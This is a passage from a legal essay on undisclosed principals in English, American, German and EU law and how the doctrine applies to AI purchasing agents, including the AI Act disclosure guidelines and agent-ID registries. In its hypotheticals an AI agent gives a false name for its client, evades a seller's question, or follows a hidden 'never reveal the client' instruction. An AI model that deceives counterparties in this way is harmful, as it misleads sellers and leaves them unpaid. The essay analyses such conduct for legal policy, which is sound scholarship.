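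The section does not cover unidentified principals, and this gave the Colorado majority another reason to rule for the law firm. Lario wrote in its letter of intent that it had "other investors or partners who may elect to join" the purchase, and the final contract referred to third parties who had agreed to take part. The majority held that Rocky Mountain had been told in these lines that somebody stood behind Lario, so Tracker was merely unidentified. Márquez objected that a company can have investors and partners without being their agent, and that a counterparty has no duty to investigate whether a principal exists. She also pointed out that an agent can commit fraud by misleading someone about which principal he has. If the majority is right, a seller who was told an outright lie can lose this remedy because the paperwork vaguely mentioned "partners".

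An agent who gives a false account of his principal may also be liable for the deal himself. In *Hersom v Bernett* (1954), a man sold stolen goods, which the buyer had to return to their true owner. The seller said that he had only been acting for someone else, but the judge did not believe his account of who that was and held him personally liable.

### The theatre ticket

In *Said v Butt* (1920), summarised in legalguide.ie's *Principal & Third Party*, an English judge released a counterparty even though nobody had lied to it. Said had fallen out with a theatre, which had twice refused to sell him a ticket, so he sent someone to buy one without giving Said's name. The theatre turned him away at the door on the first night of a play, and he sued Butt, its managing director, for causing the theatre to break its contract.

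Mr Justice McCardie held that the theatre had no contract with Said, because it was mistaken about whom it was dealing with. He regarded a first night as a special event, for which the management gives or sells tickets only to people it has chosen. He found the personal element "strikingly present", and in such a case a hidden principal may not claim the contract.

This reasoning is open to doubt. The theatre knew it was selling to the person who came to buy the ticket. Six years earlier, Cardozo had rejected the same argument from mistake because the seller got the party it intended. A better explanation is that the circumstances excluded Said from the contract, since two refusals had made it plain that the theatre would not sell to him. But the developers in *Dyster* would not have sold to Dyster either, and he got his land. Lawrence's answer was that a sale of land lacks the personal element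 of a first night. That distinction is hard to apply confidently. The chapel trustees surely cared at least as much about their buyer's religion as the theatre did about one member of the audience, and they still had to sell. *Said* is therefore a weak basis for a general right to refuse a hidden principal.

### Asking, and excluding hidden principals by contract

The official comment to section 6.11 suggests two ways for a counterparty to protect itself. The counterparty can ask the person it is dealing with whether he is acting for someone else, and it can insist on a term under which only the named parties have rights and duties.

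The seller in *Archer v Stone* asked about Smith by name, which told the buyer that Smith's involvement mattered. A seller who writes "We do not sell to Smith. Are you buying for him?" gives the agent notice and forces him to admit the truth, refuse to answer or lie. If he lies, both conditions of section 6.11(4) are met. But a seller has to suspect something before it thinks of asking, and it has to think of the right name.

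English courts have considered whether a contract's wording excludes a hidden principal since at least *Humble v Hunter* (1848). In that case, a son signed a contract to hire out his mother's ship and described himself as its owner. The court refused to let her sue on the contract as his hidden principal because her claim contradicted the word "owner". In *Drughorn v Rederi Transatlantic* (1919), a man acting for a Swedish company signed a similar contract as "charterer", the person hiring the ship. The House of Lords allowed the company to enforce it because a person can hire a ship on someone else's behalf, so the company's claim did not contradict the word "charterer". A seller who relies on a single descriptive word to exclude hidden principals is therefore taking a considerable risk.

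English judges have recently asked for clear words before they exclude a hidden principal. *Filatona Trading Ltd and others v. Navigator Equities Ltd and others* (2020) concerned a joint investment in a Moscow textile company by the businessman Oleg Deripaska and Vladimir Chernukhin, a former deputy finance minister of Russia. Chernukhin did not want to advertise his interest, so the shareholders' agreement named his then partner, Lolita Danilina, in his place. The agreement listed its parties and was, by its own terms, "complete and exhaustive", but the Court of Appeal still let Chernukhin enforce it. Lord Justice Simon observed that the drafters could have used one of several standard clauses, such as a statement by each party that it is contracting as principal and not as agent for anyone else, or a warranty that a party is not the nominee or agent of an undisclosed principal.

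*Filatona* is an imperfect guide to hidden principals because Deripaska had known all along that Chernukhin was the real investor. Lord Justice Males pointed out in the case that a person who knows about the principal and does not object can be taken to agree.

In *MSH Ltd v HCS Ltd* (2025), MSH had sold Colombian coke, a fuel made from coal, to a trading company called CTW. The contract mentioned HCS only as the company that would open the letter of credit, which is a bank's undertaking to pay the seller. HCS later brought an arbitration against MSH, saying that CTW had been buying for it. MSH argued that the contract excluded HCS, pointing to the limited role it gave HCS and to terms that restricted assignment, required confidentiality and provided that the document contained the entire agreement. Mr Justice Foxton held that these together were not enough to exclude HCS. The contract fixed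 the quality, quantity and payment terms closely, and a buyer of such a commodity may well sell it on, so it made little difference to MSH who the buyer was. He contrasted this with a contract to paint a portrait, which the painter cannot hand over to somebody else.

HCS also had to prove that CTW was its agent. The two companies had no written agency agreement and did business mostly by telephone, text and WhatsApp. No record survived of HCS approving the purchase before 28 September 2020, when CTW first became committed to it. Foxton inferred the approval from how the companies usually worked and from later messages, including one on 12 October that referred to payment terms "which we have discussed". His ruling suggests that a hidden principal can now use fairly thin evidence to prove the kind of private intention that worried the judges in *Keighley, Maxsted*.

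### What hiding costs

A principal who hides may also give up legal protection. In *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited* (2018), Lord Sumption describes a London casino that did not want banks to know that their customers gambled. When Hassan Barakat asked to cash cheques at the club in October 2010, an associated company, Burlington Street Services, asked his Italian bank for a reference without mentioning the club or the reason. The bank replied that he was trustworthy for up to £1.6 million in any one week. It held no account for him until two days later, and that account had a zero balance until it closed. Barakat bought £1.25 million of chips with two cheques and collected £427,400 in winnings. Both cheques bounced, and the club lost £802,940.

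The Supreme Court held unanimously that the bank owed the club nothing. A person who gives careless advice is liable only to those for whom he has taken responsibility, and the bank had no reason to think that Burlington was asking for anyone else. The club argued that an undisclosed principal can take over its agent's contract and should also be able to take over Burlington's relationship with the bank. Sumption replied that the contract rule is a purely legal construct that connects two people who have had no dealings, whereas liability for careless advice depends on their actual dealings.

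Lord Mance agreed, but added that the claim should have succeeded if the bank had given the reference for the benefit of an unnamed client of Burlington. On his reasoning, the club lost because it hid its existence, not just its name. Burlington could have protected the club without naming it by writing that the request was for a client.

A hidden principal may also have to pay for things it told its agent not to buy. In *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893), a man sold his beerhouse to the firm of Fenwick and stayed on as manager, with his own name over the door and on the licence. Fenwick had told him not to buy cigars, but he bought some on credit from Watteau, who had never heard of Fenwick. The bill went unpaid, and the court made Fenwick pay it. Mr Justice Wills held that a principal is liable for whatever an agent of that kind usually has authority to do, regardless of any private limits. He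 recognised that Fenwick had never presented the manager to Watteau as its agent, but thought that without this rule a hidden principal could always avoid paying a seller by pointing to a secret restriction.

Critics reply that Wills assumed what he had to prove. The manager had neither actual nor apparent authority to buy cigars. Watteau had given credit to the manager and still had a claim against him, so a claim against Fenwick was a windfall. The decision is also hard to reconcile with Lord Lloyd's first point, which requires actual authority, and the Court of Appeal of British Columbia refused to follow the decision in 1990. The best defence of the result is that Fenwick took the profits of a business that looked like someone else's, and could control what the manager bought better than a cigar merchant could. Section 2.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement leads to much the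 same result.

Agents who disclose too little can be personally liable. In *Atlantic Salmon A/S v. Curran* (1992), Chief Justice Warner considered the case of a Massachusetts man who bought salmon from two Norwegian exporters in the name of "Boston International Seafood Exchange, Inc.", a company that did not exist. When the exporters sued him for $255,548.15 in unpaid bills, Curran said he had been acting for Marketing Designs, Inc., a company set up to sell motor vehicles. It had been dissolved in 1983 and was not revived until after the exporters sued. In 1987 Curran had filed a certificate with the city clerk stating that Marketing Designs traded as "Boston Seafood Exchange", and the trial judge thought the exporters could have looked this up.

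The appeal court ordered Curran to pay the whole debt. Warner held that the exporters had no duty to search the public records, because an agent who wants to avoid personal liability must make sure that the other side actually knows who the principal is. Using a trade name did not meet that requirement. A search would not have reassured the exporters anyway, because they would have found that the company no longer existed.

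*Water, Waste & Land v Lanham* (Colorado, 1998) extended the same idea to a principal that did exist. An engineering firm did work for two men who managed a limited liability company called Preferred Income Investors. One of them had handed over a business card that bore only the initials "P.I.I.". The managers argued that a state statute protected them because it treated a company's public filing as notice to everyone that it was a limited liability company. The Colorado Supreme Court disagreed because the filing did not give the engineers notice that they were working for that company.

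A seller therefore does not need to find out who the principal is to hold the agent liable, but if it wants to cancel the sale because of who the buyer was, it will usually fail unless it asked beforehand.

### An AI agent that is asked whom it is buying for

No court in these cases had to decide what happens when the agent is a program, so what follows is inference. Suppose the workshop receives the order for 200 impellers and asks, "Who are you buying for?"

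If the agent ignores the question and just confirms the delivery date, it has not lied. The workshop can decline the order. If the workshop ships anyway, a court would probably conclude that it was willing to deal with any buyer, much as Barber was bound to a sale it had made without asking.

An evasive answer is harder to judge. The agent might name the consultancy that operates it, which would be true but incomplete, and the workshop might mistake the consultancy for the buyer. This could be a misrepresentation under Márquez's test, but the majority of the Colorado Supreme Court would probably require something more definite.

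The agent might also reply that it cannot share its client's name. The manufacturer is then an unidentified principal, and the workshop knows that it is taking a risk. If a human broker gave this reply, the workshop could also pursue the broker for the debt, but it cannot pursue an AI agent. An open refusal is the safest way for the manufacturer to stay anonymous. The workshop cannot complain that it was lied to, and, if Lord Mance is right, the manufacturer keeps claims for careless advice that a wholly hidden principal would lose.

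DeMott views software as its user's instrument. On that view, a false answer from the agent is the manufacturer's own statement, even if nobody told the program to lie. But a language model can produce a false name that no human intended or knew about. Damages for fraud would then be hard to get, because fraud requires someone who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Cancelling the deal is easier, since English and American law can both allow it for an innocent misstatement that was important to the deal.

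Which rule applies also depends on what the agent lied about. If it poses as a human trader buying for himself, it falsely denies having a principal, which section 6.11(4) covers. If the workshop knows that it is dealing with software, the manufacturer is normally an unidentified principal, and the likelier lie is a wrong name. The section does not cover that lie, so the workshop would have to rely on the general rule against misrepresentation, which North applied in *Archer v Stone*. It could not normally collect from the firm falsely named, as CSX found when it sued Recovery Express over the railcars. Nor could it collect from the program, though a human agent who gave a false name might have to pay, like the seller of stolen goods in *Hersom v Bernett*.

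The workshop would face a further difficulty with section 6.11(4), which protects a counterparty that would not have dealt with the principal. The workshop objected only to giving the manufacturer credit and would have dealt with it for payment in advance. This puts the workshop somewhere between a seller who would have refused altogether and one who would have charged more. A court could reasonably treat a credit sale and a prepaid sale as different deals, but the text of the section does not settle the point.

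The manufacturer must also have had notice of the objection. A letter warning its finance director that the workshop would send nothing more until the old bill was paid would clearly be enough. The answer is less clear if the warning went to a mailbox that only the AI agent reads. The law treats a principal as knowing what its human agent knows, but an AI agent is not an agent in that sense. However, the mailbox belongs to the manufacturer, and a firm that has software open its mail should not be better off than one that leaves its mail unopened.

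The standard clauses that Lord Justice Simon mentioned would need some adapting, because a statement that "each party contracts as principal" is of little use if the order does not identify the party. The workshop would do better to require the buyer's full legal name and to make the sale conditional on its accuracy. If an AI agent then gave a false name, even the Colorado majority would accept that definite written statement as a misrepresentation.

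The right to cancel is most useful before the impellers leave the workshop, or while cancelling can still get them back. If the manufacturer has fitted them into its machines and then become insolvent, cancelling only replaces a claim for the price with another claim against a company that cannot pay.

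## The view that the principal should always be named

Supporters of a naming rule want an AI agent to say at the start whom it is buying, selling or writing for, whether or not anyone asks. The counterparty would then know the name in time to act on it. A seller who learns the buyer's name only after delivery can sue and may be able to cancel the sale, but can no longer ask for payment in advance.

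### What a seller would do with the name

Riedl and Desai argue that a seller needs the name to judge whether the buyer has the money and can carry out its side of the contract. Suppose the 200 impellers cost the workshop $80,000 to make, the price is $100,000, and a buyer who defaults pays nothing. Ordinary customers pay 95 per cent of the time, so an order from one of them earns the workshop $15,000 on average. The dairy-equipment manufacturer, which still hasn't paid last year's bill, has perhaps a 60 per cent chance of paying, so an order from it loses the workshop $20,000 on average.

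Suppose that one emailed order in ten comes from a buyer like the manufacturer. If the workshop cannot tell which and fills them all, it earns an average of $11,500 per order. If names let it refuse those buyers' orders, the average rises to $13,500. If those buyers agree to pay in advance instead, it rises to $15,500. Without names, the workshop has to make up the difference through higher prices, which its reliable customers pay too.

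A seller may also object to a buyer who can pay. In *Dyster v Randall*, developers had to sell land to a man they distrusted because his friend had bought it for him without mentioning him. A naming rule would have required the friend to name him, and the developers could then have refused. A determined buyer could still get round the rule by having someone else buy the property and resell it to him, as in *Nash v Dix*, but that person would have to be willing to own it in the meantime.

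With the name, the workshop also knows in advance whom it would sue. If the payment is late, it can write to the manufacturer the next morning, without first having to persuade a court to make an email company or an AI provider reveal who holds an account.

Defenders of the present law answer that a seller who cares can ask. That answer is weaker when the agent is software, because a seller who forgets to ask cannot sue the agent instead, as they could sue a person. Naming also takes little effort, because the operator can add the manufacturer's name to the email signature once and it will appear under every order. The drawbacks are that the manufacturer loses its secrecy and the workshop has to check that the name is true.

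### Disclosure as part of an AI agent's honesty

Developers of language models have largely agreed to train them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai write that an honest model gives accurate information, describes its own abilities correctly and does not mislead the user. Developers drew up this standard for chatbots, where the user knows he is talking to a program and usually nobody else takes part. When an agent deals with a counterparty on its own, Riedl and Desai want it to be honest with that person as well. They think it should say that it is an AI agent and whom it represents.

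Developers could teach an agent to name its principal in the same way they teach other behaviour. They first train the model on examples of preferred replies, then use ratings from people or another model to make such replies more likely. For a purchasing agent, the examples could include opening emails that name the client.

Riedl and Desai worry about principals who use an agent to make risky deals and back out of the ones that go badly. Suppose a reseller uses a bot, like those in their restaurant example, to book forty tables for a Saturday night, sells twenty-five of the bookings and abandons the rest. The restaurant loses the income from fifteen tables, and the guests at the other twenty-five have paid a stranger for something the restaurant gives away. Nobody has guaranteed the bookings, so the restaurant's only possible claim is against the bot's developer, if it can find out who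 that is.

A name would help the restaurant spot a reseller who had done this before, but it would help less with a first-time guest or a reseller who makes up forty names. The restaurant mainly wants to know whether the person who booked will come and eat, and a name is only partial evidence of that.

Honesty is also an uncertain basis for a duty to volunteer the name. In the English and American cases, an agent who kept quiet about his principal had not lied, and a person can be honest without telling a stranger everything that would interest him. Riedl and Desai also want AI agents to be loyal to their principals except where that would break the law. A loyal human agent keeps his client's secrets, and the common law allows a client to stay hidden. An agent trained to be both honest and loyal would have to choose between the two whenever the manufacturer told it to keep quiet. Riedl and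 Desai do not say which should take priority.

An operator's instructions could also undermine training in disclosure. Companies that deploy a model usually add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. An operator could write "never reveal the client" into the system prompt, and the training would then protect the workshop only if it outweighed that instruction. A principal determined to hide could also use a model without this training. Riedl and Desai acknowledge that such models exist, though running one takes hardware and skill.

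Their proposal is narrower than a duty to name the principal in every deal. They expect existing online payment systems to handle much of the problem. A shopping agent usually reaches a seller through an application programming interface (API), a fixed channel through which programs exchange requests, and the request has to identify the buyer or a financial guarantor. Disclosure by the agent matters most where no such check exists, or where the agent negotiates and makes promises before reaching one. The emailed impeller order, with payment due thirty days after the invoice, is one such case.

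Riedl and Desai would also rely on industry practice before legislation. They point to eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year policing its site, with 4,000 trained staff and 70 people working only on counterfeits, and later won a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany. They expect courts to treat developers more favourably if they build disclosure into their agents, and think a court might hold a developer liable for leaving it out. However, the eBay case was about counterfeit goods, not buyers whose identity was hidden.

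In their 2026 article, Desai and Riedl draw on agency law without treating software as a legal agent. They use the law to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for technical ways to meet them. In one of their publishing examples, someone hostile to the United States government has software write 100,000 posts falsely calling Donald Trump a paid puppet of Russia, and another 100,000 with a false story about Nancy Pelosi. The software makes the posts look like the work of many different people and spreads them over two weeks. If every post carried the principal's name, readers would see at once that one person was behind them all. But that person would be the least likely to disclose their name, so a naming rule for publishing needs some way to catch agents that do not comply.

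### What the European Commission asks of AI agents

The European Union moved towards a naming rule in July 2026 with guidelines on Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which covers telling people that they are dealing with AI. Under paragraph 31 of the guidelines, set out in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), providers must design AI agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission's reasons are that people should know where a message comes from, that someone has delegated authority to the agent, and that someone should be accountable for the consequences. *Always read the label*, a note by the law firm Reed Smith, takes the passage to mean that an agent should identify the person or organisation behind it, in which case "I am acting for a client" would not be enough.

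The duty falls on the provider, not on the principal. Article 50 of the AI Act places two duties on providers and two on deployers, the Act's term for those who use a system under their own authority (DLA Piper, 2026). The deployers' duties concern emotion recognition, deepfakes and some published texts. If the manufacturer bought its purchasing agent from a software company, that company has to build in the disclosure. The manufacturer is itself the provider if it developed the agent and uses it under its own name.

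It is awkward to make the provider responsible for naming the principal. A provider that sells the same agent to a thousand firms cannot write the buyer's name into the product. It can require customers to enter a name before the agent will run, or take the name from the customer's account, but either way it relies on what the customer has told it. The European Commission mentions digital identity wallets as a way to make such statements verifiable. If a consultancy runs the agent for the manufacturer and enters its own name, or that of a straw principal, the provider may have done all it reasonably could and the workshop would still have the wrong name. The manufacturer and the consultancy know who the real principal is, but neither has a duty under Article 50(1) unless it is also the provider.

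The agent must make its disclosure no later than its first interaction with each person. The workshop's owner counts as a person even though she is reading the email for a company, because the guidelines expressly include people who represent a legal entity. A private individual who uses an agent for personal errands has no duties as a deployer, but the provider's duty remains. A shopper's agent would therefore have to name the shopper to a shop assistant, which raises obvious privacy objections.

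Often a provider cannot tell in advance whether its agent will deal with people. In those cases, the European Commission wants the agent to disclose itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. Conventus Law, commenting on an earlier version (where this passage was paragraph 28), describes this as a move from disclosure where interaction is certain to disclosure where it is plausible. But this fallback only has the agent disclose itself "as such" and does not mention the principal again.

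If the purchasing manager reads the agent's draft properly and sends it himself, Article 50(1) does not apply, because the workshop is then dealing with him. The article also does not cover exchanges between machines whose results are not meant to reach a person. For example, if the manufacturer's agent places a routine order with the workshop's own AI agent, the two agree on a date, and a machine prints the packing slip, the manufacturer's agent probably has no duty to name anyone.

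It is hard to say exactly which agents the guidelines cover, because they include an agent that works through other agents which then deal with people. If the workshop's software passes each order to the owner for approval, the manufacturer's agent may be covered. As sellers automate more of their dealings with buyers, the guidelines will cover fewer orders, although automated sellers are no less at risk of not being paid.

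The European Commission states in paragraph 5 that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. In the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the text was still a draft. It was to be formally adopted once all the language versions existed, and to apply only after that. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), an official web page last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted but gives no separate date for the formal adoption. The page offers them in 23 of the Union's 24 official languages, all but Romanian.

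Article 50(1) itself is binding and has applied since 2 August 2026, including to agents already on the market. Authorities can fine a provider that violates it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small and medium-sized firms). Anyone affected may lodge a complaint. But neither a fine nor a complaint would get the workshop's bill paid or stop a shipment.

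### Does Article 50(1) require the principal's name?

A provider that faced such a fine for leaving out the principal's name would have a strong defence. Article 50(1) is about whether people know they are interacting with an AI system, and a program that identifies itself as an AI has told them that. William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* notes that the AI Act does not mention agentic AI. According to Conventus Law, the Commission considered adding agentic AI when it revised the Act through the digital omnibus package, but decided against it. A court could conclude that the Commission should not use guidelines to add what it chose not to propose as law.

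Other passages in the guidelines also support the narrower reading. In paragraph 35, the European Commission lists only one thing the notice must convey, which is the artificial, non-human nature of the other side. In paragraph 50, it says that consumer and data protection law may require further information "not specific to the AI origin of the interaction". A principal's name fits that description well, since a counterparty would want it from a human agent too. The Commission's official FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, names AI agents among the systems covered and describes the duty as telling people that they are interacting with AI, without mentioning principals.

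One exception to Article 50(1) makes the wider reading even harder to defend. A provider need not give notice if it is obvious to a reasonably attentive person that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission wants authorities to apply this exception only where almost no doubt remains. But if nobody could mistake an agent's writing for a human's, the exception would remove the whole duty, including any duty to name the principal, even though the workshop would know no more about who was buying. This suggests that the legislators had only the disclosure of AI in mind, since the exception makes no sense for disclosing principals.

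The Commission argues from the purpose of the AI Act, whose drafters wanted the transparency duties to reduce impersonation, deception and fraud. A person who knows that she is dealing with a program may still fall for a worse deception if she wrongly believes it works for her bank. This is a reasonable argument for changing the law but a weak reading of Article 50(1). It would also support a ban on naming the wrong principal better than a duty to name the right one.

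Paragraph 31 may still influence how agents behave. It is meant to guide, among others, the national authorities that enforce Article 50. A provider that sells across the EU may prefer to add a line to the signature rather than be the first to test the point in court.

### Openness in German law

The idea that an agent should be open about his principal is much older than AI. German lawyers derive it from section 164 of the German Civil Code, which took effect in 1900. If an authorized agent makes a contract in the principal's name, the contract binds the principal directly. The agent need not say that he is acting for the principal if the circumstances make it clear. If the other side cannot tell that he is acting for someone else, the contract binds the agent himself, even if he can prove that he meant to act for his principal.

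This differs from the undisclosed-principal doctrine in England and America, which lets a hidden principal come forward and sue. It also does not require the agent to name anyone. An agent can disclose that it has a principal and give the name later. When someone evidently acts for a business, German courts generally treat the owner of the business as the party, even if the other side is mistaken about who that is. For example, an order placed by a shop clerk binds the shop's owner, whoever that turns out to be.

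Courts also relax the openness requirement in everyday cash sales, where the seller has been paid and does not care who gets the goods. That exception makes economic sense for the workshop's problem too, because the buyer's identity matters most to the side that has to wait for payment. A naming rule limited to sales on credit would keep much of the benefit and affect far fewer deals.

In Germany, a merchant can keep his client secret by acting as a commission agent, who regularly buys or sells goods or securities in his own name for someone else's account (section 383 of the German Commercial Code). If a commission agent bought the impellers for the manufacturer, the workshop could sue only him, though it could try to seize his claim for reimbursement against the manufacturer. The manufacturer could not enforce the contract against the workshop until the commission agent had assigned his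 rights to the manufacturer.

German law therefore lets a principal stay unnamed only if a person with legal standing takes his place in the contract. The Principles of European Contract Law, a model code drafted by scholars from across the EU, include a similar rule for an agent who promises to name his principal later. If the counterparty asks for the name and the agent does not give it within a reasonable time, the agent is himself bound by the contract.

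An AI agent cannot satisfy that condition. If the firm that runs the agent contracts in its own name, it can act as the commission agent and the client can stay hidden. If nobody takes that role, German law does not let the workshop treat the software as the debtor instead. This is the civil law's main support for the naming view, but it does not apply when a solvent firm has put its own name on the order.

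### Naming the trader to a consumer

EU consumer law goes further than section 164 by requiring actual names. Before a consumer agrees to a contract at a distance, the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 requires the trader to give its identity, address and contact details. A trader acting for another must also give the other's identity and address. The Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 requires online service providers to keep their name and address easily accessible. It also requires that people can clearly identify the person or company behind a commercial message. This last rule is perhaps the closest precedent for paragraph 31.

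These duties apply whether a human or a program writes the message. If a heating company has an AI agent sell a boiler service to a householder by email, the company must make sure she is told its name before she is bound by the contract. The European Commission confirms that Article 50(1) leaves such duties in place, so paragraph 31 adds rather little for sales to consumers. It would make the most difference where consumer law requires no name, as the table shows.

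| Deal | Must the seller or buyer name its principal under EU consumer law? | Does paragraph 31 ask the AI agent to name its principal? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's AI agent sells a boiler service to a householder by email | Yes | Yes |
| The manufacturer's AI agent orders impellers from the workshop's owner | No | Yes |
| A diner's AI agent books a table with a restaurant employee | No | Yes |
| The manufacturer's AI agent orders from the workshop's software, and no person reads the exchange | No | Probably not |

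Of these laws, only the AI Act could require a name in the second and third rows, and its text barely supports such a duty. Legislators wrote the consumer directives to protect consumers from traders, who usually know more and draft the terms. That aim is narrower than a general right to know. A householder does not have to identify herself to a shop in the same way, and a manufacturer with an unpaid bill is not obviously stronger than the workshop it owes.

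The Court of Justice has attached a stronger consequence than a fine to an agent's silence about its principal. In *Wathelet v Garage Bietheres* (2016), a Belgian consumer bought a second-hand car from a garage, and the engine failed within a few months. When she refused to pay for the repair, the garage told her that it had only sold the car for a private owner. If that was true, she had no guarantee under EU law, which gave consumers one against professional sellers but not against private ones.

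The Court held that the word "seller" could include a trader who acts for a private owner without properly informing the consumer of this. It did not matter whether the garage had earned a commission. The Belgian court still had to decide whether the buyer had been properly informed. It could consider how large a part the garage had played in the sale, how it had presented the car and how the buyer had behaved.

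*Wathelet* supports the naming view in one respect, since a consumer cannot know what rights she is buying unless she knows who is selling. But the buyer in that case did not know that the car's owner was a private individual, and the garage could have told her that without naming the owner. The remedy also worked because the garage was a business that a court could treat as the seller. If an AI agent had sold her the car, a court might by the same reasoning treat the firm whose website it ran on as the seller, but it could not treat the agent as the seller.

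### Bot laws and the AI AGENT Act

American lawmakers have mostly concentrated on whether people know that they are dealing with software. California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, forbids misleading people online about whether a bot is artificial in order to deceive them about the content of its messages and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. A person who clearly discloses the bot is not liable, so an order that began "I am a bot" would satisfy the law even if the workshop never learned who the manufacturer was. Utah took a similar approach in 2024, when it required businesses using generative AI to disclose it if a customer asked.

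These laws would not have helped most of the sellers who lost in court to hidden buyers, because those sellers already knew whether they were dealing with a human or a program. The laws may help indirectly, because a workshop that knows it is writing to a program has a reason to ask who the buyer is.

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a United States Senate bill of July 2026, would register the providers of AI agents rather than their principals. The provider's name would tell the workshop who built the software that sent the order, but not whether the buyer still owed the workshop money. A register of providers would be more useful after a default, when the workshop could ask a court to order the provider to reveal its customer. This would work if the provider had recorded who the customer was.

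## The view that agents should be traceable but principals need not be named

Supporters of traceability want somebody to keep a record of the principal behind every AI agent, but they see no need to give the name to every counterparty. They think accountability requires a reliable way to trace an action to a person, and that it can be reliable even if it is rarely used.

Chan and colleagues make the usual comparison between an agent's identifier and a licence plate. But plates work partly because every car must carry one and the police stop cars that don't. An optional identifier would be much less effective.

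He et al., who describe China's national scheme, make the fullest argument for this view. They argue that an injured person reliably has somebody to sue only if there is a path from the agent to its principal that works when someone lawfully invokes it, is closed to everyone else, and leads to one particular legal person rather than a probable match. They limit the claim to acts with legal consequences, such as fraud, injury and breach of contract.

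If they are right, somebody must be able to find the manufacturer's name. Supporters of this view still need separate reasons for keeping that name from the workshop.

### Reasons to keep the name from the counterparty

One reason is profiling. He and colleagues argue that people and small firms have a real interest in not revealing their legal identity to every platform and trading partner their agents meet, because platforms have a record of exploiting what they know about people. Suppose the manufacturer's agent asks forty suppliers for quotes on parts for an unannounced milking machine. A supplier that knew the manufacturer's name could guess at the plan, and a marketplace that handled all forty enquiries could reconstruct most of the design. A clerk might have contacted only five suppliers, so an agent that gave the name would reveal it to many more.

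A principal can sometimes be identified even when its name is withheld. The workshop needs an address to ship the impellers to, and that address may identify the manufacturer. He and colleagues accept that an agent which books one household's appointments reveals the household through its actions, and that no identity system can prevent this.

The other main reason for not requiring principals to be named is to protect anonymous speech. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax, some signed only "concerned parents and tax payers", and the Ohio Elections Commission fined her $100 under a state law against anonymous campaign literature. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the United States Supreme Court struck down the law by seven votes to two. Justice Stevens wrote that "anonymity is a shield from the tyranny of the majority", and reasoned that Ohio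 could punish fraud and libel directly without making every leafleteer sign.

*McIntyre* is a strong argument against forcing people to print their names on political messages, including messages that an AI agent writes for them. It is a weaker argument for escrow, where a neutral holder keeps the name and releases it only under set conditions, because a speaker who fears the government would not be reassured if only the government could look up the name. In *Watchtower Bible and Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that people going door to door for a cause must first register at the mayor's office, partly because registering took away their anonymity. The Court suggested that a rule confined to selling and fundraising might have survived. An American law requiring registration only for agents that buy and sell would therefore be much easier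 to defend than one that also covered agents that publish opinions.

### How courts uncover a name today

In the United States, a person can sue an unidentified wrongdoer as "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena, which orders a third party to hand over information. The workshop would probably start with the company that hosts the email account. If that company's records point to an AI provider, and the provider's records point to a consultancy, the workshop needs a subpoena for each. Any of them may have deleted its records by then.

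American judges do not grant these requests automatically, because some plaintiffs sue only to find out who is criticising them. The best-known test comes from a New Jersey appeal court in *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a case about messages on a Yahoo bulletin board. The plaintiff must try to notify the anonymous person, allow time for an objection, identify the statements at issue and produce evidence for each element of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case and the need for the name against the right to speak anonymously. Dendrite did not get the name of one critic because it had not shown that his messages harmed it.

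The workshop should find this test easier to meet than Dendrite did. In 2011 a federal appeals court said that the nature of the speech should largely decide how strict the test is. An order for 200 impellers contains no opinion, so the test should be less strict. The workshop could prove most of its case with the order, a delivery note and an unpaid invoice before it knew whom it was suing.

The English equivalent is named after *Norwich Pharmacal Co v Customs and Excise Commissioners* (1973). Norwich Pharmacal owned the patent on a chemical and knew that others were importing it, but only the customs authorities had the importers' names. The House of Lords ordered the authorities to disclose them, holding that anyone who gets mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, must help the victim by identifying the wrongdoer. English courts have since applied the rule to breaches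 of contract. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld an order that the resale website Viagogo name people who had advertised England rugby tickets in breach of the tickets' terms. An AI provider whose agent placed the impeller order is arguably mixed up in the default in the same way.

The applicant normally has to pay its own lawyers and the reasonable costs of the company that hands over the name, and can then try to recover the money from the wrongdoer. In the Viagogo case, a judge made the first order in March 2011, and the last appeal ended in November 2012. Applications go much faster when the company holding the name does not resist, but even then the workshop must spend money before it knows whether the buyer is worth suing.

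Both routes fail if nobody along the chain has recorded the principal's real name. This can happen when the agent runs on the principal's own computer or on an account opened with a prepaid card. Registration is meant to prevent this.

### The proposal of August 2026

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want the record to exist before anything goes wrong. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Dan Hendrycks and Leo Wu work at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Their article reports on a two-day meeting where 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators, standards bodies and industry discussed what AI agents will need in order to fit into existing law. Some participants designed a scheme for agent IDs.

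The manufacturer's agent would register with a third-party registry, which ties it to the manufacturer. It would then use pairwise pseudonyms, meaning a different identifier for each counterparty. The workshop might know the agent as K7 while a steel mill knows it as Q2, so the two could not discover a shared customer by comparing records. Hadfield and colleagues also use the licence-plate comparison, but everyone sees the same plate on a car, so anyone who photographs enough plates can track the car.

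A pairwise pseudonym could help the workshop limit its bad debts. If the manufacturer appeared to the workshop as K7 whichever agent it used, the workshop could refuse K7 credit after one unpaid bill without learning the manufacturer's name. However, the proposal ties the identifier to the agent, so a manufacturer that registered a new agent would presumably look like a new customer. Tying the pseudonym to the principal would be better for sellers, though each seller could then build up a long history of one unnamed buyer.

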